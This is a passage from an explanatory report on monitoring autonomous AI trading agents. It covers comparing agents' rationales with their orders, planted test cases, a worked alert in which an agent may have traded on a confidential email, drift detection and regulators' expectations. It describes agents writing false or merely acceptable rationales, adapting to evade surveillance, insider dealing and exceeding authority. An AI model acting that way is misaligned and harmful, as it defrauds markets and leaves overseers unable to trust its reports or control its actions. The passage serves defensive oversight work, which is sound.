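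Reviewers should also examine a random sample of excused cases, including those the monitor deleted from the queue. Sampling catches badly written rules but is a weak test for rare abuse. If reviewers check 300 excused cases and find no abuse, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 600 abusive cases among 60,000 excused ones.

Planted test cases measure the loss more directly. Testers add artificial abusive decisions to a copy of the records, so that no false order reaches a market, and run the monitor with and without the rule. If the monitor flags 140 of 200 planted cases without the rule and 120 with it, the rule has lowered sensitivity by ten percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 15. Some of the planted cases should resemble the honest mismatches that the rule is meant to excuse, since those are the ones it is most likely to hide. People who don't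 maintain the rules should write the planted cases, and testers should keep the identity of those cases hidden from both the agents and the reviewers.

### Handling one alert

Suppose an agent writes at 11:00 that strong earnings justify buying 5,000 shares of Alder Foods at no more than \$50.50. The account buys 3,200, and the software cancels the other 1,800 at 11:40. At 16:00 a rival announces a takeover bid, and the monitor raises an alert about the missing shares. A reviewer could handle it in this order:

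1. **Stop any continuing harm.** The reviewer checks whether the agent is still trading the shares, pauses it if necessary, and preserves the logs before any system overwrites them.
2. **Check the alert itself.** The quoted words and the turn and attempt identifiers show whether the monitor read the right rationale correctly.
3. **Recalculate the difference from system records.** The broker confirms 3,200 shares, and the market data show that the price passed \$50.50 at 11:38 and stayed there. The agent's price limit accounts for all 1,800 missing shares.
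4. **Read what the agent had read.** The stored inputs include a confidential email about the bid, which arrived at 10:50.
5. **Look at related trading.** The reviewer searches for purchases by other agents that could read the same email, and for trades in options on the shares.
6. **Decide and record why.** The mismatch was harmless, but the purchase may be insider dealing, so the reviewer escalates it.

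If the reviewer had stopped at the third step, the case would have seemed resolved. The first three steps are quick and can often run automatically. The next two take longer, so a firm might reserve them for large trades, trades made close to news, and a random sample of the rest.

A reviewer can close an alert only if the records explain the whole difference, the agent's inputs contained no restricted information, and no related trade profits from the order's effect on the price. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is not evidence that the mismatch was benign, for the reasons given earlier. Neither is a trading loss, because an insider can lose money if a deal falls through. If records are missing, the reviewer should mark the case as undetermined instead of benign and report the gap to whoever runs the logs.

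The file should let another reviewer repeat the work years later. It needs:

- the rationale, the full prompt and other inputs, and the model version;
- the order flow, including cancelled and rejected orders, and the market data;
- the limits, bands and excusing rules in force at the time;
- the reviewer's name, the evidence they examined and their reason for the decision.

FINRA lists undocumented alert reviews among its findings. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. The AFM would also have firms record each model's retraining history, changes to its objective and human interventions. EU rules on suspicious trades require firms to keep their analysis for five years, including their reasons when they decide not to report a case.

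### Small mismatches that repeat

A running total for each agent can detect small differences that always go the same way. Let $x_n$ be the number of standard deviations by which the price of trade $n$ was worse than expected. The monitor calculates

$$C_n = \max(0,\ C_{n-1} + x_n - 0.25)$$

and raises an alert when $C_n$ reaches 18. For an honest agent, good and bad prices cancel out and the subtraction keeps pulling the total back to zero. If an agent's prices are worse by half a standard deviation on average, the total rises by about 0.25 per trade.

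If the differences are independent and normally distributed, an honest agent sets off this alarm about once in 116,000 trades. For 1,000 honest agents that each make 100 trades a day, that means slightly less than one false alert a day. An agent with the half-deviation drift sets off the alarm after about 70 trades.

In the earlier example with a five-minute delay, half a standard deviation was about 0.14%, or \$360 on a \$250,000 purchase. The narrow band above would accept most of those trades individually, but the running total would trigger an alert after the account had lost about \$25,000. Because prices on the same day move together and sometimes jump, a firm should test the threshold on its own history and may need to use daily averages instead of single trades.

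The monitor should also count how often each benign cause accounts for each agent's mismatches. If one agent's orders expire unfilled five times as often as those of similar agents in the same shares, the pattern needs an explanation even if every expiry has a valid record. FINRA faults firms whose reviews missed patterns across several days, customers or types of alert, for example when the same person triggered both spoofing and wash-trading alerts.

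### Whether to use rationales at all

Some would monitor only orders and ignore rationales, because written reasons can be incomplete or deliberately false, and software can misread them. Comparing rationales with orders also adds false alarms to a system that already produces too many. If a firm then adjusts its agents' prompts until the alerts stop, the agents may just write more acceptable reasons.

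Reading rationales is useful because orders alone rarely reveal intent, on which much of the law depends. Orders are also becoming harder to interpret. The AFM notes that complex algorithms can randomise their timing, spread trades across venues and adapt to monitoring, which makes patterns harder to detect. An agent may also openly describe an abusive plan in its rationale, which a monitor that reads only orders will miss.

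However, a rationale is not the same as legal intent, so even a candid one may not settle who, if anyone, meant to manipulate the market. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, if no person is behind a financial crime. The question arose after OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction.

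Xue studied 80 episodes of heavy trading losses by language models and found that the agents' plans tended to become less varied before the losses. When the models gave only target weights, without written reasons, this sign could disappear from the text, but the intended positions still gave a warning. A firm can therefore benefit from recording what an agent intends to hold, even if it distrusts the agent's prose. In the liquidation test on DXAP, a model that read the agent's inputs and its order did only modestly better than a check based on measured features.

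Both results concern losses, not abuse, and neither compares a monitor that reads rationales with one that doesn't. A firm could make that comparison by running both monitors on the same planted cases with the same number of reviews.

Until the firm has done so, the safest approach is to run its ordinary surveillance of orders in full and let an incriminating rationale or an unexplained mismatch raise a decision's suspicion score, but never let a plausible reason lower it. A dishonest agent then gains nothing by inventing a plausible reason. False alarms will still take up review time, so the firm should give rationale-based alerts their own share of the review budget to stop them crowding out other alerts.

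### What supervisors expect

Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to have systems to detect suspicious orders and transactions. If they reasonably suspect insider dealing, manipulation or an attempt at either, they must notify the regulator without delay. The UK kept this duty after leaving the EU.

The duty covers orders that were changed, cancelled or never filled, so monitoring only completed trades is not enough. It applies on reasonable suspicion, which falls well short of proof. A firm can consider costs when deciding which alerts to generate and review, but not when deciding whether to report a suspicion it already has. The detailed rules require some human analysis and forbid telling the subject that the firm has reported them. A firm that feeds risk reports back to its agents should therefore keep surveillance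 alerts out of their prompts and memory.

The AFM found in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not yet widespread. It still holds firms fully accountable for their systems, however complex, and points to their existing EU duty to be able to reconstruct trading decisions. A firm may be unable to meet that duty if its model vendor does not supply adequate logs or version records, so its contracts should require them. Firms should also be able to show that safeguards against abuse still work after deployment and retraining. For more autonomous agents, the AFM proposes recording a person or company as responsible for each agent that can send or cancel orders. The UK's FCA has likewise reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

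In the United States, existing supervision rules apply to AI as to any other tool. FINRA warns that agents may exceed their authority and that their reasoning can be hard to audit, and it asks firms to consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, listed trade-execution agents among the kinds FINRA had observed, with varying degrees of human oversight. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* described supervision, limits on scope and audit logs as emerging baseline expectations, though FINRA had not formally changed its rules.

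FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further. Its suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Any agent that places its own orders departs from the last suggestion by design, so a firm that runs one should be ready to explain why the agent needs that access and what controls make it acceptable.
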